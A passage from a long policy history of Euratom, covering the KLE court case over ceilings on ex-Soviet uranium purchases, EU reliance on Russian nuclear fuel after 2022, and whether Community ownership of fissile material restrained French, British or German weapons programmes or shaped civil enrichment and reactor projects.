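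KLE mainly argued that the Agency had become almost a notary, because the simplified procedure required it to sign any contract that contained the required information. The Commission replied that the procedure made the process easier for companies but took no powers away from the Agency. The Agency may turn down an order if there is a legal obstacle, and the treaty forbids it to secure a privileged position for any user. If utilities as a group could get only about a quarter of their uranium from the CIS, a utility that got much more would be privileged.

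KLE's contract went beyond such a share. For a reactor that loads 20 tonnes of fuel enriched to 4 per cent each year, making the fuel takes about 160 tonnes of natural uranium.

yearly share = 0.25 × 160 = 40 tonnes

400 tonnes / 40 tonnes a year = 10 years

KLE wanted to buy roughly ten years' worth of CIS uranium in one contract. The argument that this would have privileged KLE is partly circular, because no utility would have been privileged if all of them could have bought as much Russian uranium as they wanted. The Agency therefore first had to justify having a limit at all.

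KLE argued that it could not. No article of the treaty mentioned diversification, and KLE thought the Agency was using supply policy to shield European producers from cheap imports. The Commission pointed to the Community's duty to ensure a regular and equitable supply, and to a 1986 Council resolution that called for energy from a wider range of countries. It added that the treaty also required attention to producers' interests. A few months earlier, it had told ENU that utilities could choose their producers freely. The two decisions are just about consistent, since the Agency may limit purchases from one region without having to favour mines in another.

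KLE also said there were gentler ways to secure supply, such as emergency stocks and support for prospecting. The Commission replied that these were matters for itself and the Council, not the Agency. This was a weak reply, because KLE was complaining to the Commission, one of the two bodies that could have used them.

KLE's complaint about secrecy was even stronger. The Agency had never published its limits, so a buyer could not work out in advance which contracts it would be allowed to sign. According to the Commission, there were no quotas to publish. The Agency judged each contract separately, within a range of 20 to 25 per cent, and had discussed the policy with its Advisory Committee and at a meeting that KLE's representatives attended. Producers and users had also opposed formal quotas almost unanimously. KLE therefore probably could not claim to have been taken by surprise, but a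 company still had no way to know whether its next contract would be approved.

How much the condition cost KLE is uncertain. According to trade-press figures that the Euratom Supply Agency cites, the gap between CIS prices and others was about $2.50 a pound at the beginning of 1998 and $0.50 at the end. For 400 tonnes, or about 1.04 million pounds of uranium oxide, that would be $2.6 million at the beginning of the year and $0.5 million at the end. The gap in 1993 may well have been different.

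### How far the courts let the Agency go

KLE took the Commission to court and lost in February 1997. The Court of First Instance found three legal obstacles that entitled the Agency to refuse an unconditional signature:

- the policy of diversification, with a maximum level of dependence
- prices that were not related to the market
- the privileged position KLE would have had

On appeal, the advocate general concluded that the Agency could lawfully refuse contracts to diversify supply. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 22 April 1999. According to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 1999* (2022), the judges looked only at the first obstacle, since any one of the three was enough. They found KLE's appeal on that point inadmissible because it repeated old arguments, but they also endorsed the lower court's reasoning. The Agency could treat a group of countries as one source,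 so it did not matter whether the uranium came from Russia or, for example, Uzbekistan.

The judges also repeated a test from ENU's damages case. The Agency has "a broad discretion" in matters of economic, commercial and nuclear policy, and a court will step in only for a manifest error of assessment or a misuse of powers. Few companies could meet that standard, which protected the Agency both when it declined to help ENU and when it obstructed KLE.

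The ruling on prices carries less authority because the higher court never examined that ground. The Commission had relied on a 1990 trade agreement with the Soviet Union that required market-related prices, which it took to mean prices that covered production costs and matched those of competitive producers in market economies. By the end of 1999, the Agency had not refused any contract on price alone.

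The Agency thought the KLE ruling could apply more widely. In 1998 the American government transferred between 25,000 and 35,000 tonnes of uranium to a newly privatised enrichment company, which planned to sell it. The Agency feared that large sales of old stocks would push prices so low that mines would close. Citing the ruling as its authority, it announced that it would take "appropriate corrective measures" if such sales endangered European supply. Nobody submitted a contract to sell any of that uranium to an EU utility in 1999, so the Agency did not have to test its authority that year.

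### Corfu and the informal ceilings

The Agency had begun to limit purchases from the former Soviet republics around 1992, when large amounts of their uranium reached the market. In June 1994 the member governments backed limits on imports in an unpublished political agreement known as the Corfu Declaration. KLE had received the Agency's conditional signature almost six months earlier, so the declaration gave political support to an existing practice.

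Ten years later the text of the declaration was still secret. In December 2004 the United States demanded at the World Trade Organisation that the EU release it, as Nuclear Engineering International's *USA calls for release of uranium agreement* (2004) reports. The United States claimed that the declaration effectively closed 80 per cent of the European enriched uranium market to imports. The Agency describes a narrower policy, under which utilities could on average get up to about a quarter of their natural uranium from the former Soviet republics and slightly under a fifth of their enrichment from Russia. A limit on Russia alone would not have kept American enrichers out, but without a published text, foreign suppliers had to rely on the Agency's account of what the governments had agreed.

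The United States also restricted the same uranium, but through trade law. After Kazakhstan withdrew from an agreement to limit its exports, the United States imposed provisional duties of 115.82 per cent from January 1999. The duties ended after a ruling that American industry had suffered no injury. An importer could look up the duty, while a European utility had to submit its contract to find out what the Agency would accept.

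The Agency applied the ceilings to each utility in proportion to its needs, with many exceptions. A utility could use several years' share at once and run a negative balance afterwards. Very small users could exceed their share. Contracts from before the policy were exempt, and the treaty also exempted contracts that companies had signed before their country joined the EU. If a utility bought Community uranium, the Agency also let it buy extra ex-Soviet uranium in the same deal without counting it against its share. This came close to the preference that ENU had been told did not exist, but it encouraged utilities to buy Community uranium rather than obliging them to.

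By 1999 there were two further exemptions. Utilities could freely buy natural uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, although the enrichment in it still counted as Russian. They could also freely buy depleted uranium that Russian plants had enriched back to the natural level, provided someone in the Community then enriched it further. That condition guaranteed work for European enrichment plants, which lends some support to KLE's suspicion that the policy protected industry as well as supply.

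Above all, the ceilings applied to what utilities bought and left imports unrestricted.

| Year | Former Soviet share of all deliveries to EU utilities | Delivered to utilities (tonnes) | Imported into the EU (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 23% | 2,700 | 9,500 |
| 1993 | 22% | 2,700 | 12,100 |
| 1994 | 32% | 4,500 | 12,200 |
| 1995 | 32% | 5,200 | 12,100 |
| 1996 | 43% | 6,800 | 17,600 |
| 1997 | 32% | 5,000 | 12,200 |
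| 1998 | 34% | 5,300 | 11,600 |
| 1999 | 35% | 5,900 | 9,400 |

Over the eight years, companies brought 96,700 tonnes of natural uranium into the EU, with traders and other intermediaries importing about four-fifths of it. Utilities took delivery of only 38,100 tonnes. The Euratom Supply Agency traced most of the difference to exports, stocks set aside for contracts with utilities, and stocks that had no buyer yet.

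The share delivered to utilities was above a quarter in every year from 1994. The exceptions account for at least some of the excess, and the share would probably have been higher without the policy. But the exceptions are hard to reconcile with the reasons the Agency gave KLE. It refused KLE Russian uranium so that no user would be privileged, while utilities that had signed earlier kept receiving theirs.

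### Russian supply after the invasion of Ukraine

By 2022, supplies from the CIS exceeded the old ceilings. *97% Of Europe's Natural Uranium Comes From Overseas, But Russia Deliveries Fall* (Dalton, 2023) reports that CIS countries supplied 47.47 per cent of the natural uranium delivered to EU utilities that year. Much of that was Kazakh, and the Agency had said in 1999 that it might treat the republics differently. Russia's share of enrichment was 30 per cent, also well above the old ceiling.

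After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Euratom Supply Agency declared in its *ESA Annual Report 2022* (2023) that Russia could no longer be considered a reliable partner. The Agency wrote that it had used "both its legal prerogatives and soft powers" to prevent shortages. The soft powers are advice and persuasion, which were all the Agency had offered ENU. They seem to have worked better this time, probably because utilities now had good reasons of their own to look for other suppliers.

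Russia's share fell unevenly. The Agency's uranium figures for 2023 and 2024 are in vaee's newsletter article *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia*, and those for 2025 are in World Nuclear News.

| Year | Russian natural uranium (tonnes) | Share of natural uranium | Russian share of enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,419 | 23.45% | 38% |
| 2024 | 2,185 | 15.63% | 23.6% |
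| 2025 | 2,346 | 15.98% | 22.6% |

Enrichment deliveries from Russia rose sharply in 2023, but the volume going to operators of Western-type reactors did not change, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The increase must therefore have gone to operators of VVERs, the Russian-designed reactors in Finland and several eastern member states. These operators had long depended on a single supplier for their fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods made to fit a particular reactor. Natural uranium is much easier to replace. According to *Ending European Union imports of Russian uranium*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Russia supplies only about 5 per cent of the world's mined uranium, and substitutes should not be very difficult to find.

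By the end of 2025 every VVER operator in the EU had a contract for fuel from a non-Russian supplier. This is the most important change since 2022, because a utility can now lose its Russian supplier without necessarily having to shut down its reactor. Even so, Russian deliveries of natural uranium rose by 7 per cent in 2025, and the amount of Russian enrichment rose by about 12 per cent, from 2.45 million to 2.735 million separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment work. Russia's share of enrichment fell only because deliveries from EU plants grew faster.

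From January to April 2026 the EU imported €163.5 million of enriched uranium from Russia, almost eight times the €20.7 million of a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (2026). Russian state media presented this as proof that Europe could not manage without Russia. Tim Yeo, who chairs a pro-nuclear lobby group, and the head of a Moscow think tank both attributed the rise to the timing of deliveries. April accounted for about 55 per cent of the total, and France for about 86 per cent of April's imports, or some €77 million. Nuclear fuel is shipped in a few large consignments, so four months of customs data are a poor guide to the trend. They do show that Russian enriched uranium could still enter the EU lawfully and in quantity more than four years after the invasion of Ukraine.

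### Why legislate if the Agency can refuse?

In May 2025 the Commission published a roadmap for ending Russian energy imports, which included phasing out nuclear supplies. In June 2026 the EU still had no ban on Russian enriched uranium, while the United States had passed a law banning it from 2028. On 7 December 2026 the state-supported Russian newspaper Izvestia reported that the Commission was preparing restrictions on imports of Russian nuclear fuel (Sechkin 2026, *Реактор риска*).

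For new purchases of uranium, the Commission arguably needs no new law. It can issue directives to the Agency, the Agency can refuse to sign contracts, and the KLE judgment supports refusals that aim to diversify supply. A total refusal would go further than the judges had to consider, since they approved only a cap on dependence. Still, it would be surprising if a court found a manifest error in a decision to stop depending on a supplier that had invaded a neighbouring country and used energy as a weapon.

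The difficulty is that the Agency does not sign contracts for processing. A utility that buys enriched uranium from Russia needs the Agency's signature, but one that sends its own uranium to a Russian plant to be enriched and returned only has to notify the Agency, as the Brazilian uranium case made clear. The exemption for processing therefore covers much of the trade in which Russia's share is largest and hardest to replace.

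Existing contracts are another gap. The Agency signs a contract once, and deliveries may then continue for ten years or more, so refusing new contracts would reduce Russian supply only as the old ones ran out. Material can also cross the border without the Agency's signature, as the stocks of the 1990s showed. When traders sell natural uranium to one another, they only have to report the sale, so Russian material could keep arriving even if no utility were allowed to buy it. An import ban or duty would apply to both kinds of delivery at customs.

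Legislation would also be public. KLE complained in 1994 that it could not find out the Agency's limits, and the American government was still asking to see the Corfu Declaration ten years later. If the law set dates, utilities would know when to have replacement contracts ready. It would also help the French company Orano and its British-based rival Urenco, which are expanding their enrichment plants and need some assurance that cheaper Russian supply will not return as soon as their new centrifuges are running. Russia can produce more than 27 million separative work units a year, about ten times what it delivered to EU utilities in 2025, and a case-by-case policy run by an office of 17 people offers little protection against that supply returning.

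## Did common ownership restrain any country's weapons programme?

No government is known to have abandoned, delayed or shrunk a weapons programme because Euratom owned its nuclear material. France built its bomb while it was a member, and Britain already had an arsenal when it joined in 1973. West Germany never acquired nuclear weapons, and some historians give Euratom part of the credit, but Euratom plausibly helped through its inspectors rather than through its ownership of nuclear material. West Germany also had other reasons for restraint, which were probably more important.

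### How material leaves Community ownership

The ownership chapter of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* never mentions weapons. The defence exemption is in the last paragraph of Article 84, under which safeguards "may not extend to materials intended to meet defence requirements" while they are being specially processed for that purpose, or once they are in a military establishment under an operational plan. Article 86 gives the Community title only to material under safeguards, so it loses title when the safeguards stop applying.

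Suppose a French reactor has made 80 kilograms of plutonium and the government wants half of it for warheads. The Community owns all of the plutonium while it is still in the spent fuel. When a weapons plant starts turning 40 kilograms into bomb cores, the Community no longer owns that half and the inspectors are no longer allowed to track it. France does not need the Community's consent, and it presumably owes nothing, because the entries for the plutonium in the Agency's financial account cancel out. If France later dismantled the warheads and used the plutonium as civil fuel, the Community would presumably own it again.

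It is less clear when the exemption begins. Extracting plutonium from spent fuel might count as special processing if the plant works for the armed forces. It might instead count as ordinary reprocessing, in which case the exemption would start only at the weapons workshop. The treaty does not give anyone the job of deciding. Skogmar observes that the amount of French nuclear activity open to inspection depended on where France drew the line between civil and military work.

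A state that openly makes weapons does not break the safeguards rules either. Inspectors check that material is used as declared, and Article 84 forbids them to discriminate on the basis of that use. The Supply Agency has a similar duty under Article 52, which would normally protect a buyer who wanted a bomb, so both rules are ill-suited to an owner who wants to keep its property out of weapons.

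### France: the bomb and the enrichment plant

France was preparing for nuclear weapons before the Euratom talks began. At the end of 1954 the government allowed secret studies of a nuclear weapon and a submarine, and in May 1955 it set aside secret funds for them. A committee on military applications was set up on 5 February 1956, in the first days of Guy Mollet's government, according to Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956* (2026).

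That spring Paul-Henri Spaak, who chaired the treaty talks, proposed a compromise on weapons. Members would not make strategic nuclear weapons for a fixed period or test any bomb for five years, after which Euratom would vote on whether to restore their right to make weapons. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, liked the idea and had suggested a similar pause to French visitors in February. If the five years had run from the treaty's entry into force, France could not have tested a bomb until January 1963, and would then have needed its partners' votes to make more.

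The French government had the National Assembly debate Euratom in July 1956, before signing anything. According to the *Telegram from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs to French diplomatic representations abroad* (1956), the government wanted to avoid a repeat of the defence community's failure. It assured the deputies that it understood Spaak's pause as a promise not to test for four or five years, during which no bomb would be ready anyway, and that work in France would continue. In November Adenauer accepted that France could do the research it needed to explode a weapon within four years. The final treaty contained no pause.

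France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960, three years and seven months after the debate. It was the fourth country to have nuclear weapons (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *French Nuclear Program*, 2017). The plutonium came from Marcoule in the Rhône valley, where the French atomic energy commission ran reactors on natural uranium. The defence exemption covered the plutonium once the weapons makers had it. Because France mined its own uranium, it did not have to accept a foreign supplier's conditions.

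The other members hindered France more over enriched uranium, which Skogmar describes as much better than plutonium for hydrogen bombs. France wanted a common enrichment plant, but Germany would not help pay for it as long as France alone kept the right to make weapons, and the American offer of cheap enriched uranium made a European plant look wasteful. France therefore built its military enrichment plant at Pierrelatte by itself, at great expense. The plant produced weapons-grade uranium from 1967, and France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. If Euratom slowed the French programme at all, it was probably because the other members would not help pay for enrichment.

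### Britain and the reactor at Greenwich

Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, more than twenty years before it joined Euratom. Its dispute with the Commission was about nuclear waste from the navy. From 1962 to 1996 the defence ministry ran a small reactor called Jason at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, for training and for research on submarine propulsion. When the ministry dismantled the reactor, the Commission requested data on the waste disposal. It made the request under Article 37, which lets it check whether disposal could contaminate another member state.

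The British government refused. In December 2001 the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, told parliament that the treaty did not apply to military activities, though he noted that the Commission disagreed (Hansard (2001)). The Commission took Britain to court in case C-61/03. Agence Europe's *Commission refers United Kingdom to Court of Justice for failing to apply* (2003) reports that in October 2003 the Commission referred a second dispute to the court, over waste from refitting and refuelling nuclear submarines at Devonport.

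In the dispute over Jason, the Commission argued that protecting the public from radiation was an indivisible task, since contamination is equally harmful whether it comes from a power station or a naval reactor. Britain replied that the whole treaty covered only civil uses, according to a summary of the arguments in the legal database InforMEA. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the advocate general, Leendert Geelhoed, advised the judges to find against Britain but said governments could withhold data if disclosing it would compromise essential national security.

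On 12 April 2005 the Court's Grand Chamber dismissed the Commission's case, as Times Higher Education's *Commission's case against UK for failing to fulfil its health and safety* (2005) records. The judges pointed to the Euratom treaty's preamble, which refers to peace and the peaceful development of atomic energy. They relied mainly on a comparison with the common market treaty, which the same six states had signed on the same day. Because that treaty has special exceptions to protect national defence and the Euratom treaty has none, the judges concluded that the Euratom treaty does not cover military activities at all.

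This argument is slightly awkward because Article 84 looks very much like a defence exception. The judges presumably meant that the treaty had no general defence exception, and Article 84 can be read as marking the point where civil material becomes military. Still, the Commission's reading was reasonable, because the drafters would hardly have needed to exempt military material from safeguards if the treaty had never applied to it.

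The judgment was about waste, but its reasoning also settles the question of ownership. A British or French warhead is outside Community ownership both because Articles 84 and 86 exclude it and because the treaty as a whole does not apply to it.

### How close did West Germany come?

Skogmar points out that Adenauer's promise of October 1954 not to make atomic weapons on German territory was not a very solid guarantee. It referred to the legal rule that a state may escape a commitment if circumstances change fundamentally, and it depended on the Western European Union's defence treaty, which was valid only until 1998. It also did not prevent Germany from owning atomic weapons made elsewhere or helping another country make them.

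In November 1956, a group of leading German physicists wrote to Strauss from Werner Heisenberg's house in Göttingen. Strauss had been defence minister for about a month and wanted to keep the weapons option open. Kollert (2000) reprints part of the letter, in which the physicists said that none of them would work on German atomic weapons. They would have to speak out publicly if any government planned to acquire or make such weapons, but they offered to keep the letter confidential if Strauss gave them a binding assurance.

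On 4 April 1957 Adenauer told a press conference that tactical nuclear weapons were nothing more than a further development of artillery (quoted in Schwarz 1989, *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*). Eight days later, eighteen physicists publicly refused to work on nuclear weapons. Their refusal embarrassed the government and was also a practical obstacle, because building a bomb would have required people like them.

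Strauss's best chance was a joint project with France and Italy. *Crafting the Nuclear World Order (1950-1975)*, by the sociologist Mallard (2010), describes a secret military agreement that France and Germany made in early 1957 and extended to Italy in November. By May 1958 France had offered both partners a share in producing enriched uranium. Mallard follows the French historian Georges-Henri Soutou, who believes the three governments wanted to make warheads and own them jointly. Skogmar refers only to talks, which is the safer description because the talks never produced a joint plant or warhead. Charles de Gaulle broke off the talks after he returned to power in June 1958.

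By then the Euratom treaty had been in force for five months, but Community ownership would not have stopped the project. France could have taken the uranium out of Community ownership by assigning it to defence. Because the work would have been done in France, Germany could also have kept to the letter of its 1954 promise. Germany lost this route to the bomb because the French government changed its mind.

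The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) closed most of the remaining gaps, because it also forbids Germany to receive nuclear weapons or acquire them in any other way. West Germany signed in 1969, and the five founding members without nuclear weapons ratified it on 2 May 1975. One possible exception remained, because the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had indicated in December 1966 that a future federal European state could inherit the French and British weapons.

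### Two accounts of what Euratom was for

Skogmar concludes that in the long run Euratom did less to integrate Europe than to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. It checked that Germany was keeping its 1954 promise not to make them, until the NPT took over more than a decade later. But he gives little of the credit to ownership. He writes that some of the property and supply clauses "became dead letters", while the safeguards worked.

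Mallard argues almost the reverse, that the drafters wanted to help a united Europe obtain nuclear weapons while preventing its members from building them separately. In his view, they hid this aim through what he calls opacity, in which drafters privately agree on what a text means but let outsiders believe it means something else. He distinguishes this from ambiguity, in which drafters put off deciding what the text means.

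Mallard's two main examples were the words "property" and "control", which insiders and outsiders understood differently. An American senator who read that Euratom owned all the plutonium and controlled its use would naturally assume that nobody could put it in a bomb. Insiders knew that the Commission could claim the Community's property rights only if its inspectors had found the holder guilty of misuse. They also knew that Euratom's "control" allowed a declared military use, whereas American inspectors checked that there was no military use at all.

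Mallard even thinks that American fuel sold to Germany for peaceful purposes could have ended up in French warheads. That would have depended on what the Community had promised the United States, because the Commission also has to enforce such promises.

Mallard is right that the treaty contains no ban on weapons, but there is less evidence for the motive he attributes to the drafters. According to Skogmar, Jean Monnet told American diplomats in February 1956 that every member should renounce nuclear weapons for ever. Mallard says that a year later Monnet's emissaries presented a peaceful programme in Washington that was "largely deception". Monnet may have changed course after losing the argument about a ban. But the secret agreements involved only three of the six governments and did not use Euratom's institutions. They are good evidence that some signatories wanted a European bomb, but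 much weaker evidence that the six designed the treaty to produce one.

Mallard also points out that six years after the Americans and Euratom agreed on six American power stations, the Europeans had bought only one. Skogmar has a simpler explanation, that de Gaulle did not want to depend on American technology and that uranium had become cheap and plentiful.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if one looks at what the treaty allowed instead of what its drafters intended. It made a secret German bomb harder to build, but left France free to make its own and left room for a joint European one. Neither historian claims that the treaty restrained France.

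Historians also disagree about Adenauer's nuclear aims. Geppert and Löttel (2025), in *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, describe two groups of scholars. One believes that he carefully hid an aim to make West Germany a sovereign nuclear power, but both assume that he favoured nuclear arms and that only outside circumstances held him back. If he did not much want a German bomb, there was less for Euratom or anyone else to restrain.

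### Why did Germany stay non-nuclear?

Common ownership is the least likely explanation for Germany not building a bomb. A German government that wanted one could have openly assigned civil material to defence, which would have ended the Community's title. It could also have diverted the material in secret. The Community would still have owned it, but could not have acted until inspectors noticed the loss.

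Inspection is a more plausible restraint. Germany had no military nuclear sector to close to inspectors, so Euratom could inspect all of its nuclear industry. To make a weapon, the government would have had to deceive the inspectors or publicly abandon its 1954 promise. Either would have been risky for a country that needed its neighbours' trust. But governments that never try to cheat leave little evidence of why, so it is hard to know how much inspection mattered.

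American fuel gave Washington some influence as well. American agreements with individual countries allowed American inspectors to check that the fuel was used peacefully and prohibited transfers to third parties without consent. Cutting off the fuel would have hurt the German power industry, but it would have done less damage to a determined weapons programme, because France had shown that natural uranium, plentiful by the 1960s, was enough for a plutonium bomb.

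Alliance politics probably mattered most. West Germany faced the Soviet army and relied on American troops and nuclear weapons for its defence. Washington shared custody of some warheads with its NATO allies, and Mallard says it did so partly to dissuade them from building their own. A German bomb would have put American protection at risk, alarmed France and hardened Soviet opposition to reunification.

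This explanation also fits the times when Germans have taken an interest in nuclear weapons. Adenauer's interest grew in 1956, when American plans to cut troops in Europe and the Suez crisis made him doubt his main ally. More recently, Ethik und Militär's *Non-Proliferation in an Age of Nuclear Weapons* names Germany and Poland among the countries where political leaders have suggested that having nuclear weapons could serve national security. Doubts about American protection can explain why the interest has returned, but ownership and inspection cannot, because the Community still owns and inspects the civil material in both countries.

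### How could anyone tell ownership from inspection?

The German case cannot separate the two, because the Community owns only material that it also inspects. Comparing countries helps a little.

| Country | Did the Community own its civil fissile material in the 1960s? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | Tested a bomb in 1960 |
| West Germany | Yes | Considered a joint project, then joined the NPT |
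| Italy | Yes | Considered a joint project, then joined the NPT |
| Britain | No, only from 1973 | Had weapons before, during and after membership |
| Sweden | No, only from 1995 | Worked towards a bomb, then gave up and joined the NPT |
| Switzerland | No, never a member | Studied a bomb, then gave up and joined the NPT |

The table shows that a country could build nuclear weapons under common ownership and renounce them without it. Sweden is the most useful comparison, because it had its own uranium and a serious weapons programme, which it gave up almost thirty years before joining Euratom. But six countries are too few to prove much, and they differed in many other ways.

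A second comparison, within the Community, is between enriched uranium, which the Community owns, and natural uranium, which it does not own but inspectors also check. If ownership made holders more careful, plants should have had fewer unexplained losses or broken rules with enriched uranium than with natural uranium. But inspectors have good reason to watch weapons-usable material more closely. A fair test would have to compare materials they checked equally often, such as natural uranium and uranium enriched to just above the natural level.

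The best direct evidence would be a cabinet paper or legal opinion that advised against a weapons project because the Community owned the material. If documents showed that officials worried only about what inspectors might find, that would suggest inspection restrained them rather than ownership.

Euratom's ownership of nuclear material came up in the 1967 NPT negotiations as a possible loophole. The American negotiator, William Foster, warned the Soviet side that its draft placed duties only on states, so material that Euratom owned might escape the treaty's safeguards.

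No German paper of the first kind seems to have come to light, but one still could. Geppert and Löttel note that most of the material from the second half of the 1950s has not yet appeared in scholarly editions.

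## Did it limit civil nuclear programmes?

Neither the Community's title nor the Supply Agency's rules is known to have stopped a member from building a civil nuclear plant it wanted. The six founders built much less together than the treaty's drafters had hoped, and they never built the common enrichment plant. But the main reasons were cheap American fuel, cheap oil and each government's preference for its own industry.

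### The plant that only France wanted

France raised the idea of a common enrichment plant in July 1955, within weeks of the Messina meeting. Deschamps, in *Plans for a European isotope separation plant*, gives an estimated cost of about 50 billion francs (roughly $140 million at the time) and says the plant would have taken five to seven years to start operating. France wanted enriched uranium for both power stations and weapons. For years the Americans had refused to share the technology, or even to exchange uranium-235 for French plutonium. The French nuclear budget was four times that of the other five countries combined, but France still wanted help paying for the plant.

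The plant would have used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers and the lighter isotope gets through slightly more easily. This takes so much electricity that in 1956 the American diffusion plants used about 12 per cent of US electricity production, according to Skogmar. Experts from the six countries therefore agreed on a single site, probably wherever power was cheapest.

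In November 1955 these experts agreed unanimously that Europe urgently needed enriched uranium. But the governments took until September 1956 to set up a study group, and by then President Eisenhower had offered 20 tonnes of American uranium. Spaak had already conceded that the offer made a European enrichment plant less important. In December France asked its partners to commit to starting work on 1 July 1957. Instead, according to the *Minutes of the Conference of the Foreign Ministers* (1957), on 4 February the ministers gave the study group three months to report on whether the plant was feasible. At the group's last meeting, in May, only France wanted to build at once.

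That month the plant also lost the support of Louis Armand, who had proposed it in 1955. The six governments had asked him and two colleagues how much nuclear power Europe could produce. *A Target for Euratom* (Armand, Etzel and Giordani, 1957) calculated that European enriched uranium would probably cost two to three times as much as American, because the American plants were vast and had cheap electricity and capital. The three men also expected plutonium from Europe's first reactors to replace some of the enriched uranium, so they advised that a decision on the plant could wait. In the historical part of the European Parliament's study *The European Parliament and the Euratom Treaty* (2002), Mervyn O'Driscoll calls their advice the "fatal blow" to French support for Euratom.

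The advice was reasonable at 1957 prices. But the American government set those prices and, according to Deschamps, wanted to dissuade the Europeans from building a plant. The comparison therefore reflected American policy as well as the cost of enrichment.

France's partners also feared that the plant's enriched uranium could end up in bombs. The weakness of the Community's title may have added to this fear, because France could have taken its share out of Community ownership by assigning it to defence. Cost alone would probably have defeated the project, though. France sent its partners a last memorandum in November 1957 and later built its military plant at Pierrelatte alone.

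### Urenco and Eurodif

Europe got large enrichment plants in the 1970s, but through a separate treaty and a French company. On 4 March 1970, at Almelo in the Netherlands, the British, West German and Dutch governments agreed to develop the gas centrifuge together and sell enrichment through joint companies, which became Urenco. Britain had not yet joined Euratom. The other two governments had to explain the agreement to the Commission before signing it, and the Commission accepted their explanations.

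Eurodif began at the end of 1969, when the French president, Georges Pompidou, offered to build a diffusion plant with other European countries using the technology of Pierrelatte. The Belgian Senate's *Ontwerp van wet houdende goedkeuring van de Overeenkomst met betrekking tot EURODIF* (1980), a bill with an explanatory memorandum, describes what followed. British, German and Dutch partners joined the study group in February 1972 but left after its first report that December to concentrate on centrifuges. The remaining partners founded the company at the end of 1973, and Iran joined later. Their plant at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, began producing in 1979.

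| | Urenco | Eurodif |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned the plants? | British, German and Dutch partners, with a right to equal shares | France 51.5%, Italy 16.25%, Belgium and Spain 11.1% each, Iran 10% (in 1980) |
| Who held the technology? | The three countries jointly | France |
| Who had the output? | Customers, under contracts with the joint companies | The partners, roughly in line with their shares, and other customers |
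| Who owned the enriched uranium? | The Community, if it was for users in member states | The same |

The Community's ownership does not cover plants, and the Supply Agency does not sign enrichment contracts, so neither affected the cases in the first three rows.

The Urenco partners wrote much more practical rules. Under their treaty, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), a joint committee of the three governments decides on technology transfers, exports and the sites of major plants. Each government has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so any of them can block a sale of centrifuges abroad. No partner may exploit the process commercially outside the partnership. The companies must do their best to meet orders from the three countries. If that requires a new plant, they must build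 it, provided the customer's government or firms in that country cover any shortfall in funding. The Euratom Supply Agency also has a duty to meet orders, but it has no plants of its own that it could expand to do so.

Eurodif's partners bought a share of the output in advance. Belgium's share was meant to cover its reactors' needs until 1990. At full capacity the plant could produce 10.8 million separative work units a year, so Belgium's ninth came to 1.2 million units, or about 315 tonnes of fuel enriched to 3 per cent. When needs changed, the partners could trade shares. Barzashka, in *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, cites a 1977 American report that put Italy's share at 25 per cent and France's direct share at 28 per cent. By 1980 Italy's share had dropped to 16.25 per cent and France's direct share had risen by about the same amount, to bring ownership closer to each country's rights to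 the output.

But the shares gave no access to the technology. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* points out that this reduced the risk of proliferation, but left the other partners poorly placed to judge decisions such as whether to invest in new equipment. The partners also depended on the French government to allow fuel exports. Iran lent $1 billion for the plant in 1974 and paid another $180 million for enrichment in 1977. It cancelled its orders after the 1979 revolution, but later asked for the uranium. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran got $1.6 billion back in a settlement and kept its indirect share in the company, but never received any fuel.

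Europe thus had two rival enrichment groups. In February 1974, the Urenco governments invited France to discuss coordinating their projects (Hansard, 1974). Cooperation began about thirty years later, when the French company Areva decided to use Urenco's centrifuges and the two companies set up a joint venture to develop and make them. The governments approved the joint venture through another separate treaty, published in the Dutch Tractatenblad (2005).

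### Reactors and the fast breeder

The Community owns enriched uranium but not natural uranium, so a utility in the 1960s could have avoided much of Community ownership by choosing a French reactor, which ran on natural uranium. Most utilities instead chose American light-water reactors, which need enriched uranium, and France itself switched to them at the end of the decade.

O'Driscoll's European Parliament study calls the dispute over the two types a "reactor war". France wanted Euratom to adopt its design. The others saw American licences as a quick way to catch up with France, and in 1963 and 1964 General Electric and Westinghouse began to offer complete power stations at competitive prices. The American government also guaranteed the fuel. These advantages are enough to explain the choice of American reactors. If Community ownership was a deterrent at all, it was too weak to outweigh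 them.

Euratom had its own reactor project, ORGEL, at Ispra in Italy. It used natural uranium, heavy water and an organic liquid coolant, and it was in decline from 1962. By then most members had national research centres competing for the same scientists. German officials had a rule of thumb that Germany should do at least twice as much nuclear research at home as it did internationally. By the mid-1960s the ratio was closer to four to one. In 1968 the Commission complained that utilities had awarded their orders "solely to domestic contractors".

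The Community's ownership of nuclear material should have mattered most for the fast breeder reactor. A breeder burns plutonium and turns uranium-238 into more plutonium than it uses. The Community would own both the fuel and the product. *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom*, a conference paper on the French and Italian industries, describes how the Commission tried until 1969 to have a 1,000-megawatt breeder built as a Community project. French, Italian and West German utilities decided to build it outside the Community framework, and it became Superphénix, in south-eastern France.

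Article 87 gave lawful holders an unlimited right to use the plutonium, so the Commission, unlike an ordinary owner, could not demand a role in the project as a condition of releasing it.

### Who decides how much plutonium to make?

National governments and their utilities decide on civil nuclear programmes. At the end of 2024 France had 113.7 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, according to *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), a summary of government figures by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Of this, 14.45 tonnes belonged to foreign customers, mostly Japanese, and is presumably exempt from Community ownership because it came in for reprocessing. The other 99.25 tonnes, 3 tonnes more than a year earlier, would be enough for about 12,400 bombs by the IAEA's planning figure.

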